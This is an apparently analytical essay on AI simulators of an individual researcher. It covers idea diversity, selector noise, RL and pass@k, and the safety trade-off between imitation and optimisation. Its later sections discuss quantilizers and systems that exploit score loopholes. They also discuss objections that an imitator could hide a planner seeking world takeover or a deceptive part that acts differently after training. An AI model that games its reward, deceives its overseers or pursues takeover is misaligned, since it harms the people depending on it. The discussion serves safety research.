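In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) give an example in which average quality seems to have mattered more. They compared students' ideas for new products with GPT-4's, and measured quality by potential customers' willingness to buy. The AI ideas were more alike, but were seven times as likely to be among the top 10%. The products were for college students and had to cost less than $50, so the result may not carry over to research. Ideas with similar content can also differ in quality.

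Repetition also lowers the expected quality of the best idea. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, an AI agent wrote 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics. After a program removed ideas whose text was very similar to that of an earlier one, only about 200 per topic remained. If each distinct idea counts as one draw, the expected best is 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.6 for 4,000 draws.

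The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The figure does not show that the agent's output was less varied than a person's would be. Our researcher has only three approaches to her problem, so 4,000 perfect draws would contain only three distinct approaches. A builder has to compare a simulator's output with the person's to learn whether the simulator repeats itself too much.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared newer models' ideas with those in published papers. For each of 11,683 papers, they gave nine models the titles and abstracts of four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it, and each model proposed its own idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were meant to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the ideas in the real papers. Combining existing methods was the main technique in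 23% to 39% of the models' ideas, but in only 5% of the human ones.

However, the human figures show the variation between researchers. A single researcher might be as repetitive as a model, but with a different habit. Chen and colleagues therefore show that general models have a narrow taste in research, but not how much the output of a simulator of one person should vary.

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of automated research, raises the possibility that this narrowness is a structural property of current models, which adding more AI agents would not fix. Terwiesch and colleagues are more optimistic about product ideas. They found that newer models gave more varied ideas than older ones, and that combining models from different companies or giving the model random personas or constraints also increased variety. As the number of ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, they kept covering more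 of the range of possible ideas, although the AI still had difficulty reaching some areas that people had explored.

A random persona does not help simulate one particular researcher, because the added ideas would not be hers. A builder could instead vary things that change for her from week to week, such as which papers she has just read.

Drawing each idea independently of the others may not lose much either. Girotra and colleagues had 44 students work in groups of four for 30 minutes, either together throughout or alone for the first ten minutes. Groups whose members started alone produced about 28 ideas on average, compared with 12 for the others, and their ideas were slightly better. Ideas that built on the previous one were no better than the rest. But research ideas can develop over months, much longer than these half-hour sessions.

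### How well people recognise a good idea

For some kinds of research, a program can test every draw by running code on test cases or checking a formal proof. Most research ideas have no such test, and evidence suggests that people are not good at judging them.

After 30 minutes, each group of students picked what it thought were its five best ideas. A separate panel rated the business value of every idea from 1 to 10. For the groups that started alone, the average ratings were:

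| Ideas | Average rating |
|---|---|
| All ideas | 4.79 |
| The five best, according to the panel | 6.03 |
| The five the group picked | 4.63 |

The averages of 4.79 and 4.63 come from separate statistical analyses, so the small gap between them means little. But the groups failed to pick out their best ideas, since their rankings had a correlation of only 0.16 with the panel's.

Experts judging research proposals did not do much better. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* split the reviewers into two halves and checked whether the halves agreed about which ideas belonged in the top and bottom quarters. They agreed 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. By the same measure, reviewers agreed 72% of the time on papers submitted to a major machine learning conference, where they could see the results. The best AI judge agreed with the human reviewers 53% of the time.

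Si and colleagues then tested whether the reviewers' scores predicted how the ideas would turn out. They randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each to carry out, 24 from AI and 19 from humans, without telling them which kind they had. New reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects from 1 to 10.

| | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement, AI ideas | 5.65 | 3.90 |
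| Excitement, human ideas | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The AI ideas ended up with lower average scores, but the final difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. Si and colleagues found that the first reviewers had often assumed a method would work, while the later reviewers could see whether it did.

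The AI agent's method of choosing ideas may also have contributed. The agent had a language model rank its many proposals and submitted the top ones. If that model and the human reviewers rated ideas higher for the same superficial features, the ranking would have favoured ideas that looked better than they were.

The correlation between overall scores before and after the work was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. With so few ideas, each figure has a margin of error of more than 0.4, so the reviewers may have been moderately good judges or no better than chance.

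### What a noisy selector costs

A selector is the person or program that picks the best of several draws. If its scores have a correlation of r with real quality, and both are normally distributed, then

Expected quality of the selected draw = r × expected quality of the true best

where quality is measured in standard deviations above the mean.

| Correlation with quality | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
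|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

A selector with a correlation of 0.16 loses 84% of the gain, and taking more draws helps little. At that correlation, gaining one standard deviation would take nearly three billion draws. With 100 draws, raising the correlation from 0.16 to 0.5 triples the gain, whereas taking ten times as many draws increases it by less than a third.

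A pass-or-fail test has a similar problem when good ideas are rare. Suppose that only C works and that the test passes 90% of proposals that work and 5% of those that don't. Out of 100 draws, it passes 1.8 proposals of C on average and 4.9 of A or B, so only 27% of the proposals that pass are C. That is much better than the 2% among all draws, but someone still has to try about four passing proposals, on average, to find one that works.

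### One attempt and many attempts after reinforcement learning

A developer could try to train a model to produce C more often, so that fewer draws are needed. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does this for problems whose answers a program can check, by rewarding correct answers. Researchers measure the effect with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula as for C.

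Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. The trained models solved more problems in one attempt, but the original models solved more when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts per problem solved about 9% more of the problems before the training than after it.

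Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution used correct reasoning. They conclude that this training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. But training on a stronger model's solutions could add new ones.

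*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) explains why practice can differ from the earlier calculation, in which rewarding only approaches that work raised the probability of C from 0.02 to 0.75. Training usually compares a small group of attempts at the same problem. If the only solution has a probability of 0.02, 85% of groups of eight contain no success. All eight attempts then get the same reward, so comparing them provides no training signal. Meanwhile, training on easier problems makes the model's outputs less varied in general, and the rare solution can disappear before it earns enough rewards.

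Zhou's remedy first samples eight attempts at each problem from the original model. If none succeeds, training keeps the model close to its original distribution on that problem instead of rewarding success. In three training runs with Qwen2.5-7B, this method did better than ordinary training, whether the model had one attempt or many. It preserves rare solutions but cannot create ones the original model lacked.

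Researchers disagree about how general the loss is. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a planned sequence of problems can teach a model to do things the original could not. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes the findings as mixed and inconclusive across tasks and setups. The experiments by Yue and colleagues and by Zhou used fairly small, older models, so they do not show how much variety today's largest models have lost.

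A developer can also train directly for the best of many attempts, the subject of *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026). If p is the chance that one attempt solves a problem, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times that increase. With k = 1, improvements on all problems count equally. With k = 100, an improvement on a problem that the model solves 2% of the time counts 13.5 times as much as it would with k = 1. If the model solves the problem 10% of the time, the improvement counts only 0.003 times as much as with k = 1, because 100 attempts would almost certainly solve that problem anyway.

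Someone building a simulator of a researcher should test the starting model, because reinforcement learning may have removed approaches like C before the model saw any of her papers. Testing only the model's first attempt would not reveal this loss.

### The case for a single answer

A user who has time to pursue one idea and no quick way to test it, such as the head of a laboratory, may get more from one reliable answer than from 100 unsorted ones. The reviewers in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* spent 32 minutes on each proposal, so reading 100 would take an expert about 53 hours. If the expert's scores have a correlation of 0.16 with real quality, reading all 100 improves the chosen idea by 0.40 standard deviations. A best guess that removes the researcher's careless errors might improve the idea as much and take half an hour to read.

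More draws can even make the result worse if the selector has a consistent weakness. Suppose that one proposal in 100 has a hidden flaw and always looks better to the selector than C, which in turn always looks better than A and B. The selector then picks C only if C appears and no flawed proposal does, which has a probability of 0.99ⁿ − 0.97ⁿ for n draws. This probability peaks at 39% with about 54 draws and falls to 5% with 300, because a flawed proposal has very likely appeared by then. Selecting from many draws can therefore favor proposals that fool the selector, which is also a safety concern.

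Two things weaken this case. Reading time depends on the number of distinct ideas, and 100 perfect draws from our researcher contain at most three. More reviewers can also help. If one reviewer's scores correlate with quality at 0.16 and reviewers' errors are independent, the average of ten reviewers' scores correlates with quality at about 0.46. But that takes ten times as much reading, and averaging doesn't correct for a flaw that every reviewer misses.

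A single best guess is the better choice when the user has one try and no good way to compare ideas. If a program can check each draw in seconds, the user has little reason to draw only one.

### A ranked list of distinct ideas

A builder can group the draws by idea, as for the best guess, and list each idea once with its probability, instead of showing only one answer or all 100. For our researcher, A comes first and B second, and the list still includes C for anyone who wants to look further.

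The list is ordered by what she would probably propose, but someone looking for the best idea also needs to know the chance that each idea works. If they will test the ideas one at a time until one succeeds, the average time is shortest when they go in order of chance of success per hour of work, regardless of how likely she was to suggest each idea. Suppose A, B and C have chances of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and that testing A or B takes 100 hours but testing C takes only ten. Starting with C and then trying A and B takes about 163 hours on average, compared with about 176 for the order in the list.

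A list made from 100 draws has a 13% chance of missing C, and if C appears only once or twice, its estimated probability will be rough. If the list has 200 distinct ideas instead of three, the user still needs a selector or can read only part of the list.

### Which target suits which task

An author who wants to know whether a particular researcher will recommend their paper needs the best guess, which is right more often than a random draw, and the probability that it is correct. The most original verdict the researcher might give is not especially useful here.

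**Generating approaches** is the task for many draws. The builder should sample at a temperature of 1, because lower temperatures make C much rarer, and put the available effort into the best feasible test. If the only selector is about as good as the reviewers above, a short list of distinct ideas is more useful than a single winner, because the user can run small pilot experiments on several.

**Reviewing a draft.** The verdict and the comments need different targets. An author can usually check a specific objection against the text, so it helps to collect objections from several draws. If the researcher would notice a flaw in 30% of her readings, five draws have an 83% chance of including it at least once. Mistaken objections accumulate too, so the list should show how many draws included each one. An objection that appears in most draws is probably one she would make, but one that appears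 only once may still be correct.

**Carrying out a long chain of steps.** Suppose a project has 100 steps and a random draw is correct at each step with probability 0.98. The whole chain is then correct only 13% of the time. If the simulator draws each step three times and uses the result that at least two draws agree on, each step is correct with probability 0.9988 and the whole chain 89% of the time. This works only when errors are independent. It doesn't fix steps the researcher usually gets wrong, so the builder also needs outside checks at the difficult steps.

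A research project combines several of these tasks. A simulator could draw many approaches at the start, when trying something unusual takes little effort, and use its best guess for the routine steps once the user has chosen an approach. A user who wants to know how the researcher would really have done the project should sample the steps as well.

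## Safety reasons for staying close to the person's distribution

Drawing many samples and picking the best can find approach C, but it can also find a harmful output that the researcher would hardly ever produce, if the selector favours it. Some alignment researchers therefore want AI systems to imitate people rather than optimise (search for whatever scores highest on some measure). An optimiser may choose actions that no person would consider, whereas an exact imitation does harmful things only as often as the person would.

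### A copy as safe as the original

In *Against mimicry*, published on Arbital, alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do and then does it. The copycat will not, for example, plot to take over the world unless the user would do so in its place. Christiano thinks this is a real advantage, but he also thinks the approach is seriously flawed because few realistic systems could copy a person exactly.

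Cohen and Hutter (2025) are more optimistic in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, so training an imitator to be hard to tell from people makes such behaviour less likely. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over long periods, which developers train to be as competent as possible, and they want regulators to treat the two differently.

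Their argument covers only extinction. People also commit fraud, leak secrets and make careless mistakes, and an accurate imitation would do the same.

### How much each method can raise a risk

Suppose a person would produce a harmful output in a given situation with probability e. If the simulator matches her distribution exactly, a single random draw from it is also harmful with probability e.

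A selector that picks the best of n draws can choose a harmful output only if at least one draw is harmful. If each draw independently has probability e of being harmful, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which is at most n × e. This limit holds even for a selector that picks a harmful output whenever there is one. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) applies the same expression to single outputs to bound how far selection can move a model from its original distribution.

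A simulator that always gives the person's most likely output raises that output's probability from p to 1, a factor of 1/p. Approach A has a probability of 0.58, so its factor is 1/0.58, or about 1.7. If the harmful approaches have a combined probability below 0.58, A cannot be one of them, so always choosing A is safer than drawing at random.

Long texts don't have this protection. If a text involves 100 choices like the earlier 60–40 coin tosses, always producing the most probable text multiplies its probability by 1.5 × 10²². That text could be a harmful one that she would almost never write. Choosing the most probable idea and then drawing a random proposal that expresses it avoids this problem. If the idea is A, no proposal becomes more than 1.7 times as likely.

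The table shows the limits when e is 1 in 10,000.

| Method | Largest increase in an output's probability | Chance of harm, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | none | 0.01% |
| Random proposal that uses A | 1.7 times | 0.017% |
| Best of 10 draws | 10 times | 0.1% |
| Best of 100 draws | 100 times | 1% |
| Most probable text of 100 choices | 1.5 × 10²² times | 100% |

These limits describe the worst case. When a selector can detect harmful outputs, choosing from many draws is safer than taking a single one, so the limits matter most when nobody can be sure what the selector will miss.

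### Quantilizers

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a compromise between imitation and optimisation. It ranks the person's possible outputs by a score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution and draws at random from that. No output becomes more than 1/q times as probable, so if the person's outputs cause harm with probability e, the quantilizer's do so with probability at most e/q. Average harm is limited in the same way. With q = 0.1, it is at most ten times what it would be when drawing from the original distribution.

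Suppose the score ranks C first, B second and A third. With q = 0.1, the top 0.1 of the probability consists of 0.02 from C and 0.08 from B, so the quantilizer proposes C 20% of the time and B 80%.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has the same limit as the best of 100 draws. If quality is normally distributed and the score measures it perfectly, the quantilizer's output averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100. Taylor proved that no other method with the same limit can have a higher expected score.

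A builder can approximate this quantilizer by drawing 10,000 outputs and picking one at random from the best 100. On average, 10,000 × e of the draws are harmful. Even if all of those are among the best 100, the chance of picking one is at most 100 × e. Taking the single best draw instead would raise average quality from about 2.7 to 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. But if e is 1 in 10,000, it would also raise the maximum chance of picking a harmful output from 1% to 63%.

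Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. When a system quantilizes one decision after another, the factors by which it can raise the probability of each choice multiply. With q = 0.1 at each of five decisions, a sequence can become 100,000 times as probable as it is under the person's distribution. If the system ranks complete projects instead, the factor stays at 10, but the builder has to generate whole projects before choosing one.

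The limit also does little to protect good habits that the score ignores. Suppose the researcher includes a check for leaked test data in 70% of her proposals, and the score gives no credit for it. The top 1% could all lack the check. Here e is 0.30 and q is 0.01, so the limit e/q is 30, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves a more general version. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the value the score leaves out has an upper limit. If that value can be arbitrarily good or bad, only matching the person's distribution exactly gives any guarantee. According to *When to use quantilization*, the second assumption is the appropriate one for a fully general, autonomous task.

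Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated score differed from the real goal. In one, a pinball game, a player can earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Systems trained to maximise the stated score exploited such loopholes in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers at the real goal. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation on one task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task covered by the theory's guarantee. The results therefore support limiting optimisation more clearly than they support using quantilizers instead of plain imitation.

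### Forecasting the person and the simulator

An observer who can forecast a person's outputs can also forecast those of a simulator that samples faithfully from that person's distribution. If a colleague correctly expects one in five of the researcher's proposals to need human participants, one in five of the simulator's proposals will need them too. The colleague doesn't have to predict the proposals' details or be able to write them.

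One mathematical reason to expect the colleague and the simulator to agree is that two Bayesian forecasters who see the same data eventually make the same predictions, as long as neither rules out anything the other considers possible. But reaching agreement could take far more data than anyone has. The colleague and the simulator might also agree quickly about how useful the proposals will be and much more slowly about how safe they are.

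Training a simulator to achieve results can make it unpredictable. Suppose a researcher's proposals A, B and C win funding 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. Once in 10,000 times, she submits proposal D, which repeats the funder's published plans and always wins. Among her funded proposals, about 68% are A, 31% are B and one in 2,600 is D. A builder who instead submits random draws from a simulator of her and keeps the winners gets the same mix, so a colleague who knows her funded work can still forecast the result.

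Reinforcement learning that rewards funding gives a different mix. With a reward of 1 for winning and a penalty strength β of 0.05, the best possible simulator would produce D 99.5% of the time, while the colleague would expect mostly A. The training favours outputs that make success certain, whereas most of her own successes depended partly on luck.

This difference disappears when the output alone determines the reward, as when the reward depends only on whether a program compiles. A strong reward for compiling then ideally leaves the programs that compile in their original proportions to one another. The colleague only needs to know what the researcher's programs usually look like when they compile.

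### Could an imitator contain a dangerous planner?

Several objections to the safety of imitation are based on the idea that a system good enough to predict people must contain something that plans. David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that we should expect an imitator of human decisions to learn roughly how people plan. He worries that superhuman planning may be simpler to describe than human planning, so a learner biased toward simple explanations might learn superhuman planning instead.

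Cohen and Hutter reply that the training data would count against this, because even very careful human work looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure a task succeeds. An advanced learner should tell the two apart and correct its model. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, a post proposing that imitations could help prevent dangerous AI, Krueger suggests that a neural network might learn general planning first and human limitations later. That would leave a dangerous period during training, which the reply about a well-trained imitator does not rule out.

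Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a good predictor must decide what to think about, and that the part that decides might seek control of the world to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part has only ever observed its choices affecting the computation it belongs to, so the simplest model of its effects includes only that computation. Yudkowsky has also argued that a system that can simulate human planning contains a planner, which might find that controlling people serves its goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that a subroutine can work out a plan without carrying it out. For example, it can work out which emails would get computers built without sending any of them.

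A further objection builds on work by Hubinger and colleagues on reinforcement learning. A network might contain a part with its own goal that imitates people during training and acts differently afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that, during training, this part would do nothing useful except approve the predictions of another part that models people. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the part with its own goal. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive and depends on the network's design.

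The last two objections are more unusual. Gwern Branwen describes a model that treats its own recent actions as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI and acts out the rest. Cohen and Hutter answer that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of their stories would not contain a workable plan. Christiano suggests that a predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are generating its data and will insert errors when it is useful to them. Cohen and Hutter reply that a similar explanation without those beings would be simpler.

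These replies make a takeover by a pure imitator seem unlikely. But many simulators are not pure imitators, because their builders start from chat assistants already trained with reinforcement learning, or add it later, as in Turing-RL. The argument from imitation does not cover the effects of that training.

### When the imitation is not exact

Christiano's main objection is that "the best imitation" can be a bad target when an exact one is impossible. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can fail exactly as the person does. If the robot always fails, it matches the person 5% of the time. If it always stacks the blocks, it never matches, because the person never takes that long. So by this measure the best imitation always fails, although the user would want the slow success.

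*Just Imitate Humans?* replies that a good enough learner will learn whatever human abilities it can, and that wanting the robot to succeed in its own way amounts to wishing for a safe AI that goes beyond imitation. This is a fair defence of imitation's aims, but it accepts that imitation may not get the task done.

A small error in the simulator can matter more than the person's own risk. Suppose the simulator gives a total probability of d to harmful outputs that the person would never produce. The limits then depend on e + d instead of e. If e is 0.0001 and d is 0.01, one draw is harmful about 1% of the time. For the best of 100 draws, the chance of a harmful output is at most 64%, and almost all of that limit is due to the simulator's errors. Likelihood training penalises such errors only lightly, so a good log loss does not rule them out.

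*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how further training can exploit these errors. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, here an imitator, may not keep the trained model close to the people imitated, as developers hope it will. The trained model and the people can both have a small divergence from the imitator, while the trained model's divergence from the people is infinite because it does something they never would.

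Their main result concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. For any program that fits a person's record, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then does whatever maximises the reward. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program gets at least 2⁻²⁰ (about a millionth) of the shorter one's weight. The record cannot reduce this share, because both programs made the same predictions for everything in it.

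After such an event, a reinforcement learner can follow the longer program from then on, at a total KL divergence of only about 20 bits from the imitator. A larger record hardly helps, because simple things that have never happened before keep happening. Cohen and colleagues note that developers of self-driving cars still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

They also fine-tuned a language model with a penalty for departing from Mixtral-8x7B, a base model. The fine-tuned model exploited simple behaviours that the base model had not ruled out, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They say the systems of the time were too weak to show the exact failure described in the theory. The problem also depends on optimisation; without it, a sample from the imitator would follow the longer program only about one time in a million.

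### Long chains and rare successes

A simulator that works through a project also has to continue from its own mistakes. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a result by Ross and Bagnell. If an imitator makes errors at a rate of ε in the situations the person gets into, its total error over a task of T steps can grow in proportion to T² × ε. The first mistake may lead to a situation the person never faced, where the imitator has nothing to copy.

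Suppose a project has 100 steps, the chance of a first mistake is 0.001 at each step, and every step after a mistake is also wrong. The simulator gets about five steps wrong on average, compared with 0.1 if it always recovered immediately. Ross and Bagnell found a training method that makes the error grow only in proportion to the number of steps, but it requires tasks where recovery is usually possible.

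Selecting for very rare successes also makes the simulator's errors matter more. Suppose the researcher would solve a hard problem one time in a million, and one in 10,000 of the simulator's outputs is a false solution that passes the test, of a kind she would never write. Then only about 1% of the outputs that pass are real solutions. Looking for approach C would be safe at the same error rate, because her probability of 0.02 is 200 times the probability of a false solution.

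Asking for work from far in the future creates a similar problem. If a user requests a paper that the researcher would write in 2050, hoping for ideas she hasn't had yet, the simulator has to go far beyond her record. It might also predict that AI systems will be writing papers under people's names by then, and imitate one of those systems instead of her. Her low probability of doing harm would then not make the output safe.

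### Asking the person when unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda propose an imitator that asks the person for help when it is unsure. It considers several plausible models of her and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With the remaining probability, it asks her to choose.

Suppose again that the record cannot show whether her odds for A, B and C are 0.58, 0.40 and 0.02 or 0.02, 0.40 and 0.58. The lower probabilities for the three options are 0.02, 0.40 and 0.02, which add up to 0.44. The imitator therefore chooses for itself 44% of the time and asks her the other 56%. As it learns which model is right, it needs to ask less often.

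Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that events unlikely to happen with the person in charge have a limited probability with their imitator in charge, even if the environment never restarts. In a small simulation, the person chose restaurants for a travel agency's clients, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left.

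The simulated person followed one of about half a million simple rules, and the imitator was given the full list. A real researcher is much harder to model, and the general method needs too much computation to run without approximations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that a reinforcement learner kept close to this kind of imitator would avoid the problem they found, but they could not test this in practice.

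A cautious imitator also proposes rare ideas less often. In the example, it proposes C on its own only 2% of the time, even if the researcher favours C. Plausible models of her are likely to disagree most on a new research problem, so the imitator would often have to ask her for the idea that the user wanted from it.

### Bad days at scale

Exact sampling also reproduces the person's rare harmful mistakes. If she does something harmful in one task out of 10,000, she might never do it in her career. But a thousand copies that each complete ten tasks a day would have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful output on any given day. A best guess would avoid these rare mistakes, but if her most likely choice is harmful, every copy that faces the same task makes the same mistake.

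People may also behave badly in situations unlike any they have faced, as commenters on *Just Imitate Humans?* point out. Working as one of a thousand fast copies would be such a situation. Nobody has observed how the researcher behaves in it, so her ordinary e is a poor guide.

Another commenter doubts that safe imitation will arrive in time, because an imitator has to model a person in great detail, while a dangerous system could ignore details irrelevant to its goal. The post's author answers that a system trying to take over the world would also need a good model of how people think strategically. In Arbital's *How common is imitation?*, Christiano suggests that imitation may stop working as systems become more capable, and that developers will then replace or supplement it. If they supplement it with reinforcement learning, the limits based on the person's behaviour may no longer hold.
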